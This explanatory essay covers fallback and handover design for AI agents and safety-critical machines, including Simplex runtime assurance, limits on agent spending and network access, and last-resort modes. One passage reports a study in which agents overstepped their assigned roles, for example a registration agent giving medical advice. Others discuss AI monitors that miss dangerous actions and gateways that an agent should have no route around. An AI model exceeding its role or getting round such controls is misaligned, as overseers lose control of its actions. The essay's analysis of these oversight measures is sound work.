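Budgets catch agents that never finish, but that happened in only 30 of the 450 runs with faults. Among tasks that the agents completed both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. A single time limit for all work is also hard to choose. Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, while the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. A ten-minute limit would interrupt many large tasks but let a 45-second job run for more than ten times its normal length. Companies should probably set a separate limit for each kind of task based on past successful runs, much as roboticists set conformal thresholds from whole runs.

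Both models in the experiment came from one family, the tasks were easy when there were no faults, and another model assigned the scores. Public problem reports also overrepresent permanent faults, since few people report an error that disappears. Stronger models may diagnose faults better, but in this experiment the 120B model kept no larger share of its normal score than the 20B model, though the uncertainty was wide. The frameworks seemed to matter more, perhaps because they pass errors to the model differently. Iannillo and colleagues call that evidence suggestive.

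### When a handover is worth its cost

Suppose that some combination of these signs gives a probability *p*ₐ that the agent will fail if it continues. A person who took over would fail with probability *p*ₕ. Failure causes a loss *L*, and the handover costs *C*, which includes the person's time and the delay. The expected cost is

*p*ₐ*L* if the agent continues, and
*p*ₕ*L* + *C* if the person takes over.

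The handover is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second, or

(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ)*L* > *C*.

Handing control to a person lowers the expected cost when the agent's probability of failure is above *p*ₕ + *C*/*L*, where *p*ₕ is the person's probability of failure, *C* is the cost of a handover and *L* is the loss from a failure. If a failure loses $10,000, a handover costs $50 and the person fails 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.02 + 50/10,000 = 2.5%.

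The threshold changes a great deal with the loss and the person's reliability:

| Loss from failure | Threshold if the person fails 2% of the time | Threshold if the person fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 52% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 7% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| $100,000 | 2.05% | 20.05% |

A handover that costs $50 is never worthwhile if the possible loss is $50 or less. If the possible loss is very large, that cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the person is more likely to succeed than the agent. The person's failure rate should be the rate for someone who has just taken over a half-finished task, which may be much higher than the rate for someone who did the work from the start.

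Overconfidence can make an agent continue when it should hand over control. The worst agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted a 23% chance of failure when the true figure was 78%. If failure would cost $100 and the person fails 2% of the time, the prediction is below the 52% threshold for handing over, so the agent would continue even though the true figure is well above the threshold. Engineers can correct the agent's predictions by comparing past ones with results, provided that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

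The rule also applies to a reviewer's blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 17% of the actions blocked by both of auto mode's stages are dangerous. With a possible loss of $10,000, the threshold is 2.5%, so it would be worth asking a reliable person about every one of these blocks, even though most are false alarms. Only 1.1% of the quick filter's blocks would be correct, which is below the threshold. If the possible loss were $100, the threshold would be 52%, and even the two-stage blocks would not be worth a person's time.

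Samani and Atkeson apply similar reasoning to whether a check is worth running. In the block-stacking experiment, GPT-4's 100 checks caught only seven invalid plans and wrongly rejected one valid plan. Checking is justified only if the benefit of avoiding those seven failures outweighs the effort of running the checks and the loss of the valid plan.

At a threshold of 2.5%, many agents should not work alone. On the easiest of Li and colleagues' three sets of questions, the agents succeeded about half the time, and no warning sign could bring their failure probability down to 2.5%. Monitoring is more useful for an agent that normally fails less often than the threshold. Suppose the maintenance agent fails to install 1% of routine security patches, and a missed patch would cost the company $10,000 on average. The agent can normally work alone. But if the patch service returns the same error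 four times, the agent will probably fail, so its failure probability is far above 2.5%.

Whether the agent should hand over still depends on whether an engineer could do better. If she can download the patch from another source, her chance of failure may be 2%, and the handover is clearly worthwhile. If the patch service is the only source and it is down, she will fail too. Her chance of failure is then close to the agent's, so waking her at three in the morning costs $50 and has almost no benefit.

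## Switching to a verified backup, and why it needs a bounded task

When a system is about to fail, it can wake an engineer or hand control to a simpler program that engineers have already shown to be safe. The handover takes a fraction of a second at any hour. The F-16 fighter has a collision avoidance system of this kind. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

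In that case a machine took over from a person, but the same design can take over from a neural network. A common version is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A verified backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still recover the situation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

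Musau and colleagues point out that a decision module would be perfectly safe if it always chose the backup, but the car might never arrive. The hard part is letting the capable controller run for as long as possible without switching to the backup too late.

Simplex is attractive for AI because the proof of safety covers only the decision module and the backup. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the proof gets no harder as the capable controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the capable controller, and regard the backup as an addition to it.

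### Safe now, and still recoverable

The *safe set* contains every state in which the machine is breaking no limit. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine inside the safe set from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".) In their example, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in the safe set, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it is not in the recoverable set.

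Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a formal version. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the next state if the machine is in state *s* and receives command *a*, and let *β*(*s*) be the backup's command in state *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest part of the safe set with this property:

if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R*.

The decision module must switch to the backup whenever the capable controller proposes a command *a* for which

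*f*(*s*, *a*) is not in *R*.

To prove that the machine stays safe, suppose it starts in *R*. If the capable controller's command would keep it in *R*, the decision module lets the command through. Otherwise the backup acts, and its command keeps the machine in *R* by definition. The machine is therefore in *R* after every step, and every state in *R* is safe. The proof holds however the capable controller chooses its commands.

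The decision module may also switch earlier than it must. In practice it usually does, because engineers can rarely calculate *R* exactly and instead use a smaller set that they are sure about.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose that a robot is driving towards a wall at *v* = 2 m/s and can brake at *a* = 1 m/s². The sensors, the decision module and the brakes together take *τ* = 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot needs a distance of

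*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 × 0.2 + 4/2 = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres.

The decision module must therefore switch when the robot is 2.4 metres from the wall, because the robot rolls 0.4 metres before the brakes respond and then needs 2.0 metres to stop. If the module switches at 2.0 metres, the robot has only 1.6 metres left when braking begins and hits the wall at √(4 − 2 × 1.6) ≈ 0.9 m/s.

The 2.4 metres is enough only if the robot holds its speed during the delay. If the capable controller is faulty and accelerates the robot at 1 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the robot covers 0.42 metres and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs another 2.42 metres to stop, for a total of 2.84 metres. The formal condition therefore tests the command that the capable controller proposes as well as the robot's current position and speed.

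### Variants of the design

In the original Simplex, engineers prove before deployment that the backup works from every state in the recoverable set. After a switch, the capable controller stays off until a person enables it again, so the reversion is latched.

Neural Simplex, the version by Phan and colleagues, automatically returns control to the neural network once the machine is well clear of danger. While the backup is driving, the network keeps proposing commands that are not carried out, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs of a small rover among obstacles. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions. The extra training reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and increased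 the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. The retrained network still needed a backup, and the improvement may be smaller elsewhere because the obstacles were the same in training and testing.

The proof of the backup is often the hardest part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace it with a check at every step:

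1. The capable controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller extends this command into a full plan that ends in lasting safety. For the robot near the wall, the plan might be "drive for another tenth of a second, then brake to a stop".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one and carries out the first command.
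4. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller proposes. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, an accurate model of the machine and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan. If these conditions hold, a mistake in the backup controller makes the decision module reject more plans, which reduces performance but doesn't cause an accident. The backup can therefore be a neural network too.

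Black-Box Simplex was tested in simulation on F-16s flying towards one another, with a backup based on neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex interfered less and let them come within 1,600 feet.

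A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one instead of switching to a backup. If the robot is one metre from the wall, its highest safe speed is about 1.23 m/s, because 1.23 × 0.2 + 1.23²/2 ≈ 1. A filter could hold the robot to the highest safe speed as it approached, whereas Simplex would brake it to a stop. Designers can also prove that a filter keeps the machine within a recoverable set. This set can be larger than in Simplex because the filter may use any command, not only the backup's.

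However, the filter has to find the closest safe command in every control cycle, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list several ways this can go wrong. The calculation may not finish in time, the limits may conflict so that no command satisfies all of them, and near a boundary the filter may turn on and off so rapidly that it wears out the motors. They are also sceptical of blending, in which the machine follows a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average may send the machine straight into it.

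### What happens on real machines

All these proofs are about a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they no longer hold if the real machine differs significantly from the model. For example, if a wet floor reduced the robot's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², it would need 2.9 metres to stop instead of 2.4.

Jäger and colleagues measured how much this matters for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The decision module chose between two verified backups, and the researchers repeatedly caused faults in the main controller. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres.

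With the same one-step lookahead, the physical robot's largest deviation was between 5.4 and 11.4 metres, depending on the backup and the curve. A more realistic simulation with slipping wheels suggested that ten steps would be enough, but the real robot still deviated by up to 1.11 metres with that setting. Only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. The 15-step setting was tested in about 70 interventions, too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. The researchers found it by trial, so the robot's safety no longer depended only on the proof but also on tuning. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that a proof can replace the tuning.

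Switching decisions took little computing time, averaging 0.03 milliseconds and reaching at most 4.1 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond control cycle. In three runs on an urban test track, a neural network drove the robot and the backup intervened briefly about once per run. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

Because their rover slipped on a corridor floor, Nesti and colleagues also had to find by experiment the distances at which a simple controller should limit the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, limit it to 1 m/s, or stop the rover. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began a safety stop within 100 milliseconds, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. The network ran in a separate part of the computer with no direct access to the motors, for the same reason that a cloud-maintenance agent should have no route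 around its gateway. For a second machine, which balances a pendulum, they left out the one-step prediction that the guarantee requires, because the computer had little time to spare. The omission never caused a problem in their tests, but they say designers should take it into account.

### What the guarantee needs

The robot near the wall meets four conditions. Engineers can measure its state, predict what a command will do, define what counts as unsafe, and build a backup that can do the job. The table compares the robot with two agents, one that moves an online shop's database to a new system overnight and one that negotiates a contract with a supplier.

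| | Robot near a wall | Agent migrating a database | Agent negotiating a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Distance and speed | Rows copied, errors and free space, but not whether every value is right | The draft and the messages, but not what the supplier knows or intends |
| Model of what happens next | The braking equation | A trial on a copy, which leaves out other programs that use the data | None with known limits |
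| Definition of unsafe | Touching the wall | Easy for lost rows or a late opening, harder for wrong data | Depends on the alternatives, and may be unclear for years |
| Backup that can do the job | Brakes | Restoring the old database, until customers have used the new one | Stopping, which may lose the deal |

Parts of the migration resemble braking quite closely. Suppose the shop must open at 6:00, restoring the old database takes 90 minutes, and stopping the agent's work cleanly takes ten. If the migration isn't finished by 4:20, the decision module has to switch. Switching at 4:30 would be too late, even though the shop is still closed and nothing has gone wrong yet.

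The recoverable set shrinks sharply when the shop opens, because new orders then exist only in the new database. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour, restoring the old database six hours later would lose 1,200 orders. Engineers can prevent this by writing each new order to both databases for the first week. This enlarges the recoverable set by changing the task, without making the agent more reliable.

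The contract is much harder. If the agent tells the supplier that the company could pay up to $80,000, no backup can make the supplier forget it. Phan and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can turn off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the patient's body. The decision module therefore has to predict, before each dose, whether the patient's blood sugar would fall too low even with the pump off.

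The decision module can use equations to make that prediction for the pancreas, but it has only text to work from in the negotiation. A program could block any message that contains "$80,000", but the agent might write that the budget is the same as last year's, and the supplier may remember last year's price. To block every message that reveals the limit, the decision module would need information about what the supplier knows and could infer.

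### The argument from open-ended tasks

The Simplex proof covers every command a capable controller might give, but only for the limits that engineers wrote down beforehand. A robot near a wall needs few limits, and a careful engineer can list most of them. An open-ended task can go wrong in far more ways, and people give such tasks to an agent partly because nobody could write rules for doing them well. For an agent that negotiates contracts, a decision module that could recognise every bad contract would need much of a good negotiator's skill, and it would be about as hard to verify as the agent.

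Zheng and colleagues take a similar position on large models in physical systems. They write that applying formal verification directly to open-ended neural components raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend concentrating proofs on parts whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently.

The backup doesn't have to finish the task if leaving it unfinished does no harm. If an agent is writing code in a separate copy of the project, the backup can be a program that stops the agent, and the company loses only the agent's time. But a half-migrated database may be unusable, and a supplier who gets no answer by Friday may sell to somebody else. In those cases the company would need a backup that could finish the migration or answer the supplier, and no simple program can handle the negotiation.

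A second AI model could also decide what is unsafe. This can prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't provide a Simplex guarantee if the model misses any unsafe actions. Claude Code's auto mode resembles Simplex, with a classifier as the decision module and manual approval as the backup. But the theorem of Mehmood and colleagues requires a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan, and the classifier misses some dangerous actions.

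### Limits on spending, deletion and network access

Some parts of an open-ended task still meet all four conditions, and engineers can put firm limits on those parts without understanding the rest.

Spending is the clearest case. The state is the money already spent plus the money committed, and the gateway blocks any purchase that would take the total over the limit. Commitments matter because they continue after the agent stops, much as a robot keeps rolling after it is told to brake. If the limit is $500 and the agent's rented servers cost $40 an hour and take half an hour to shut down, the shutdown must start when spending reaches $480. If the agent signs a 12-month contract at $100 a month, the gateway should count the full $1,200 immediately.

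With a limit of $500 a day, the agent can waste at most $15,000 in a 30-day month, and the company can decide whether to accept that risk. The limit doesn't ensure that the purchases are sensible. Refusing a purchase can also do harm, for example if the website needs a replacement for a crashed server after the agent has spent its budget.

When the agent deletes data, the gateway can move it to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing it, and the agent gets no permission to change what is there. The rule also has to cover overwriting, because an agent can wipe out every customer's address by replacing it with a blank, without deleting any records. If the gateway keeps the earlier version of everything the agent changes, engineers can undo any mistake noticed within 30 days, but one found later, such as in the annual accounts, may be permanent.

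A limit on network access is a list of the addresses the agent may contact. The migration agent needs only the old database and the new one, so the gateway can block everything else. If the list has no gaps, the agent can't send customer data to an outsider, even if it has misunderstood something or been tricked. But the negotiating agent has to write to the supplier, so its list must include the supplier's address, which is where a leaked price limit would do the most damage.

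An agent can cause serious harm while staying inside all three limits. Suppose that the new database stores prices in cents and the migration agent converts them from dollars twice. The agent moves every row, deletes nothing, spends nothing, and contacts no outside address. When the shop opens, an $80 lamp costs $8,000. Engineers should probably add a rule that compares prices before and after the move, but it would catch only this kind of mistake. They could restore the right prices from the saved versions, but they couldn't cancel orders that customers had already placed with other shops.

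For the contract, the company can add a rule that no agreement takes effect until a lawyer approves it. This prevents the agent from binding the company to terms nobody has read, provided its messages can't count as acceptance. But the lawyer may see only the final draft. If the agent revealed the price limit in the third of 40 messages, a draft at $79,000 may look reasonable, and the lawyer can't tell that the supplier would have accepted $60,000.

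## The minimal mode that must always work

Limits on spending, deletion and network access reduce the harm an agent can do, but they don't determine what happens to a half-finished task when every more capable mode has failed. The A330 has a mechanical backup for when all its more capable modes fail. The backup has few parts that can break and doesn't need computers or electrical power.

The last mode of an AI system needs the same qualities. It should be simple enough for one engineer to read in full. For example, it could be a short program that withdraws the agent's write access and pages whoever is on call. It should share as few parts as possible with the modes above it, because the failure of a shared part could disable them all. It also needs to be able to reach a state in which waiting does no harm. For the maintenance agent, that may only require leaving the servers as they are.

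The last mode also needs regular tests, because nobody notices a fault in a mode that isn't in use. Suppose the short program has a 1% chance each month of breaking unnoticed, perhaps because a password expires. If engineers test it once a year, a fault lasts six months on average before they find it, so the program is broken about 6% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.5%. In general, if *λ* is the breakage rate and *T* is the time between tests, the program is broken for approximately *λT*/2 of the time. A useful test makes the program actually take over, say for an hour on a quiet Sunday. Checking only that it starts would not reveal, for example, that it pages an engineer who has left the company.

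### Six candidates for the last mode

| Last mode | What happens | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent takes no further action | Something has to keep acting, or the half-finished work does damage |
| Hold | A simple program keeps things as they are and accepts no new work | Waiting does harm, because a battery runs down or a deadline passes |
| Finish the current step | The agent completes the action under way, then stops | The step is the mistake, or it needs the part that failed |
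| Roll back | Software restores an earlier state | People have already acted on the newer state |
| Fixed rules | An ordinary program makes the decisions | The situation is one that the programmers didn't foresee |
| A person | An employee takes over the task | Nobody is available in time, or nobody can tell what the agent has done |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, points out that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping may be right for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but a balancing robot that cuts its motors falls over. Stopping can also be dangerous for a platform carrying a person or a robot holding something hot or fragile. Depending on what still works, such a robot may need to retreat slowly, brace itself or put its load down first. These actions all take power, so the survey recommends accepting a task only if the robot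 has enough resources to recover safely as well as to finish.

Similarly, the agent that moves an online shop's database overnight needs different last modes at different stages. While it is copying rows, it can stop, because the old database is still complete. Later it has to switch the shop's programs from the old database to the new one. If it stops after switching the website but before switching the warehouse, new orders go into one database and stock changes into the other. Neither database is then complete, which is worse than having every program on the same one, old or new. At this stage, a short program with a list of the connections should either finish the switch or reverse it. Once the shop has opened and is writing each order to both databases, the best choice is probably to keep writing to both until an engineer decides what to do.

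The designers therefore have to choose a last mode for each stage in advance. Something other than the agent has to record which stage the task has reached, because the agent itself may have failed.

### Checkpoints, compensating actions and what nobody can undo

Rolling back requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state. With a checkpoint every hour, a rollback loses half an hour of work on average. A rollback helps only if the checkpoint is older than the mistake. If the migration agent converts the shop's prices twice at 2:00 and engineers notice at 9:00, every checkpoint since 2:00 contains the wrong prices.

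A rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. If the refund desk restores yesterday's database, the record of an $80 refund paid today disappears, but the customer still has the $80. The desk might then pay the same claim again.

When an action has effects outside the system, the usual remedy is a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one without erasing it. For example, an agent books a flight and then a hotel for an employee, then learns that the conference is full. It cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The airline may still keep a fee. Database engineers call a sequence of steps with compensating actions a saga. A cancellation can also fail, so the last mode needs a record of which steps the agent completed and which cancellations remain.

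Sometimes nobody knows whether a step happened. If the connection drops after the refund desk tells the bank to pay but before the bank replies, repeating the request could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer without a refund. The standard solution is to attach a unique number to each request so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The last mode can then safely resend any request whose outcome is unknown.

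Some actions can't be adequately compensated for. A customer who receives a correction has still read the first email, and changing a leaked password doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it. Nobody can restore a deleted file that had no copy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends planning for recovery by preserving stable intermediate states and reversible actions, so an agent should leave irreversible steps as late as possible, after everything else has succeeded. After such a step, going forward may be safer than going back. If the refund desk has told a customer to throw away a broken lamp because a new one is coming, the last mode should send the new one.

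### A solar telescope with four levels

Few published accounts of working systems describe both a language model at the top level of control and every fallback level below it. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe one such system, which has run a solar telescope on the Chinese coast since April 2026. Software agents analyse clouds, image quality and the Sun's active regions, and a language model uses their reports to decide what the telescope should observe.

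| Level | What plans the observations | What Tong and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model reached over the network | Carries out a plain-language command in under 5 seconds |
| 1 | A smaller language model at the station | No benchmark yet, because the station lacks the hardware |
| 2 | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler | Responds in under half a second; the older control system had run for two and a half years |
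| 3 | Observers working by hand | No test |

A monitor calls the remote model repeatedly. After three consecutive failed calls, each with a five-second limit, the system drops to level 1, all in less than a minute. At level 1, the analysis agents also stop using a language model and produce plain data summaries within a tenth of a second. A single successful call restores level 0, so the reversion isn't latched.

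The monitor detects only that the model has stopped responding, so a poor choice of observation does not trigger a reversion. The scheduler checks every command against the telescope's physical limits, and further limits in the software, electronics and mechanics protect the instrument, but a safe command can still point the telescope at the wrong target.

Level 2 is the strongest part of the design, because the rules are much simpler than a language model and have a long record of use. But they distinguish only clear skies from cloudy ones and cannot detect a solar flare, so the telescope would keep taking routine pictures and miss the rapid exposures needed during a flare. That is acceptable as a last mode for a telescope, but less so for a station that monitors space weather.

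Tong and colleagues ran most of their tests on archived data from before the deployment. The cloud detector, for example, found every case of cloud on ten dates without a false alarm. These tests provide evidence about the analysis but don't show whether the telescope observes well after losing its model. They have not tested heavy snow or dust storms, which could plausibly also cut the station's network. In regular use, they plan to isolate the telescope from outside networks and rely on the model at the station, so the system's highest level would be one that has no benchmark.

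### Traffic lights, power lines and a process plant

Researchers have measured something close to the effect of losing the language model in a system that controls traffic lights. In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate messages such as "ambulance coming from the north" into 16 numbers, one for each way through a junction, where a 1 gives that movement priority. A separate neural network uses these numbers, along with the queues and waiting times, to choose which lights turn green. If the language model fails, all 16 numbers become zero and the network keeps running.

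Payra and colleagues prove a bound on what the controller loses if it stops pursuing emergency priority. The best achievable total reward falls by at most

*α*_E *R* / (1 − *γ*),

where *α*_E is the weight on emergencies, *R* is the largest size of any single reward and *γ* is the discount on future rewards. In pretraining they use *α*_E = 2, out of weights that add up to 5, and *γ* = 0.95. The bound is then 40*R*, while the largest possible total is 100*R*. A guarantee that the controller loses no more than 40% of the maximum is fairly weak, and Payra and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a failed language model, because the controller then also lacks information.

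In their simulations, switching off the emergency objective raised the average wait for emergency vehicles from 23 seconds to 72, while the average for all vehicles hardly changed, from 78 seconds to 75. Emergency vehicles still waited less than the 91 seconds they averaged at lights with fixed timing. The experiment removed the objective from the controller instead of cutting off the language model during a run, so it gives only a rough idea of how a failure would affect waiting times.

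An input of 16 zeros is also ambiguous, because the network receives it both when there is no emergency and when the system can't tell. The network therefore responds to a failed language model as if there were no emergency. A simpler source of the same 16 numbers, such as a control-room button for each approach, would keep the most important function available. The design allows this because any method that produces the numbers can replace the language model.

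A power grid needs a fallback that still makes active choices, because customers stay without electricity until somebody restores it. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, have language models propose and choose repair plans after an outage. The models may use only actions that a program has listed as possible, and a simulation checks the voltages and line loads. If the model that chooses between plans gives an invalid answer or none, a fixed rule selects the plan with the highest score

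*S* = *λ*₁*L* + *λ*₂*N* − *λ*₃*V* − *λ*₄*I*.

Here *L* is the restored load, weighted by priority, *N* is the number of critical loads restored, and *V* and *I* measure violations of the voltage and line limits. The operator sets the four weights. An engineer could check the result with a pocket calculator, which is useful in a mode of last resort.

The rule's performance is unknown. In the reliability check on the largest of three test networks, the models gave only valid answers, so the rule never took over. It also would not take over if a model made a valid but poor choice. The nearest evidence comes from a search program without a language model, which Chowdhury and Li used for comparison. It restored 3–6% less weighted load than their system in five of six settings and 24% less in the sixth. Losing the language models might therefore make little difference most of the time, but the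 search program looks further ahead than the scoring rule.

Their system also rolls back any action that breaks a limit, returning the simulated network to its previous state and continuing from there. On a real grid, reopening a switch would restore the earlier layout but would not repair a transformer that had overheated in the meantime.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a time limit to trigger the last mode. After a fault in a simulated process plant, language models propose a recovery, a simulation tries it, and fixed checks approve or reject it. If the checks have approved nothing when time runs out, a separate safety system takes over and follows a fail-safe strategy. On a liquid-mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 51. Five of GPT-4o-mini's nine failures involved a degraded pump, which it tended to switch on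 although the recovery plan didn't call for it.

A time limit is an attractive trigger because it doesn't require anyone to diagnose why the model is failing. The limit must be short enough to leave the safety system time to act, which is the same recoverability condition as in Simplex.

### When the agent itself decides to hand over

Agents also give up tasks on their own initiative. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, examined how this changes as problems accumulate. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering patients in an emergency department, and ran each job five times per model, for a total of 120 runs. Each run had three stages of increasing difficulty: light, medium and heavy. Each stage added problems with the equipment, the patient and the staffing or queues, while earlier problems stayed unsolved.

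Under light difficulty, the agents mostly looked for another way to do the job themselves, and only 10 of the 120 plans involved human support. That number rose to 111 under medium difficulty and 120 under heavy. The number of plans that left the core of the task to a person rose from 0 under light difficulty to 54 under medium and 88 under heavy. The agents seem to have handed over the work gradually, asking for help before giving up the task.

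It is harder to judge whether the agents yielded at the right time, because the researchers recorded what the agents proposed but not whether it was appropriate. The researchers designed the later stages to leave fewer ways out, so some increase was inevitable. The agents also never had to carry out their plans.

The handovers were often vague. Under heavy difficulty, all 120 plans relied on people, but only 62 made a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. In 49 plans, the agent went beyond its assigned role. At the medium stage, one registration agent was already telling a patient to keep firm pressure on a bandage, which may have been good advice but was outside its role.

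According to Bai and colleagues, a handover needs a specific recipient and request, supporting evidence, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement matters most when the handover is the last mode, because until somebody accepts the task, the agent has only sent a message. The agent therefore needs another safe mode, usually holding, in case nobody replies. The organisation may also lack people who can do the work by hand, which is a separate problem.

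### Hidden dependence

A last mode that looks independent can still fail along with the modes above it. The telescope's scheduler takes over when the language models fail, but it also checks their commands while they work. If the scheduler breaks down, the telescope loses both its fallback and one of its safety checks. Constant use as a checker would help by revealing many of the scheduler's faults, but the part that plans observations is not tested this way while the models are in charge.

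A second language model is a common fallback, but it often shares more with the first than its buyers realise. Models from different companies may run in the same cloud company's data centres. The refund desk may also reach both through one login service or pay for both from one account, which can run out of credit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a robot's duplicate sensors may also share a clock, a processor or a power supply. It recommends that balance, braking and load support work without the network. The refund desk could similarly keep its fixed rules and a daily copy of the orders on an office computer.

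Dependence is harder to notice when an AI system maintains its own fallback. Suppose the refund desk has fixed rules that approve any claim under $50 if the order is less than 30 days old, and the AI systems keep these rules up to date. In April they misread a new supplier contract and change 30 days to 300. The error has no effect for months because the AI systems are deciding the claims and the rules are not in use. When the AI systems fail in December, the desk switches to the rules and, because of the April error, starts paying refunds on lamps that customers bought in the spring.

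The desk can prevent this by letting the AI systems propose changes to the rules but not make them. It can also run the rules on last month's claims and have an employee review the cases where the rules and the AI systems disagree, which may expose mistakes in either.

Data can create the same problem. Suppose the rules refuse any claim that an AI system has marked as suspicious. If the AI system fails, it stops marking claims, and a rule that treats a missing mark as "not suspicious" will approve every fraudulent claim under $50, much as the traffic controller assumes there are no ambulances when the language model fails. Claims with a missing mark should go to an employee instead.

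A list of everything each mode needs, including passwords, data and people, will reveal some of these connections, and a planned outage will reveal more. Engineers can block the company's access to its cloud account for an hour, at a time when they can restore it quickly, and see what stops working. They may find that their outage alerts depend on the same account.

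## Telling people what has been lost

An alert can reach the right people and still leave out what they most need to know. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris reverted to alternate law over the Atlantic and stalled about a minute later. All 228 people on board died when it hit the sea. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructs what the pilots could see and hear.

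### Air France flight 447

The trouble probably began when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. To guard against this kind of fault, the flight control computers change to alternate law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second. They did so, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected at almost the same moment. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over.

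Several systems had identified the cause, but each reported only the functions it had lost. The crew could learn from the messages that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the aircraft was in alternate law. No message showed that the computers had rejected the speed measurements, information that would have pointed the crew to the unreliable airspeed procedure. The display has only seven lines and ranks messages by priority, and its contents changed quickly. The BEA concludes that reading the messages took time and attention away from the flight path.

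A message that named only the cause might not have been enough. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot said that they had lost the speeds, yet neither pilot started the procedure for that failure. A better message would also have named the procedure.

The message about alternate law was also inexact, because it included the words "PROT LOST" although one protection, the limit on load factor, still worked. Only a red flag beside the speed scale explicitly showed which variant of alternate law applied. A message of a few characters is enough for a trained pilot only if it identifies a single mode.

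The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until the stall warning sounded. After 54 seconds the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turn the warning off, a rule meant to prevent false warnings. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped again.

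The BEA thinks it was already too late to recover when the captain returned, a few seconds before the 54-second warning ended. The messages in the first minute therefore probably mattered more than the later gaps in the warning. The BEA also lists surprise, gaps in training and how the pilots shared the work among the causes, so nobody can say whether a clearer announcement would have saved the flight.

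It recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for crews when a check like the one for blocked probes triggers. It also asked for reviews of the stall warning's low-speed cut-off and of the guidance bars, which had vanished from the pilots' displays and reappeared by themselves.

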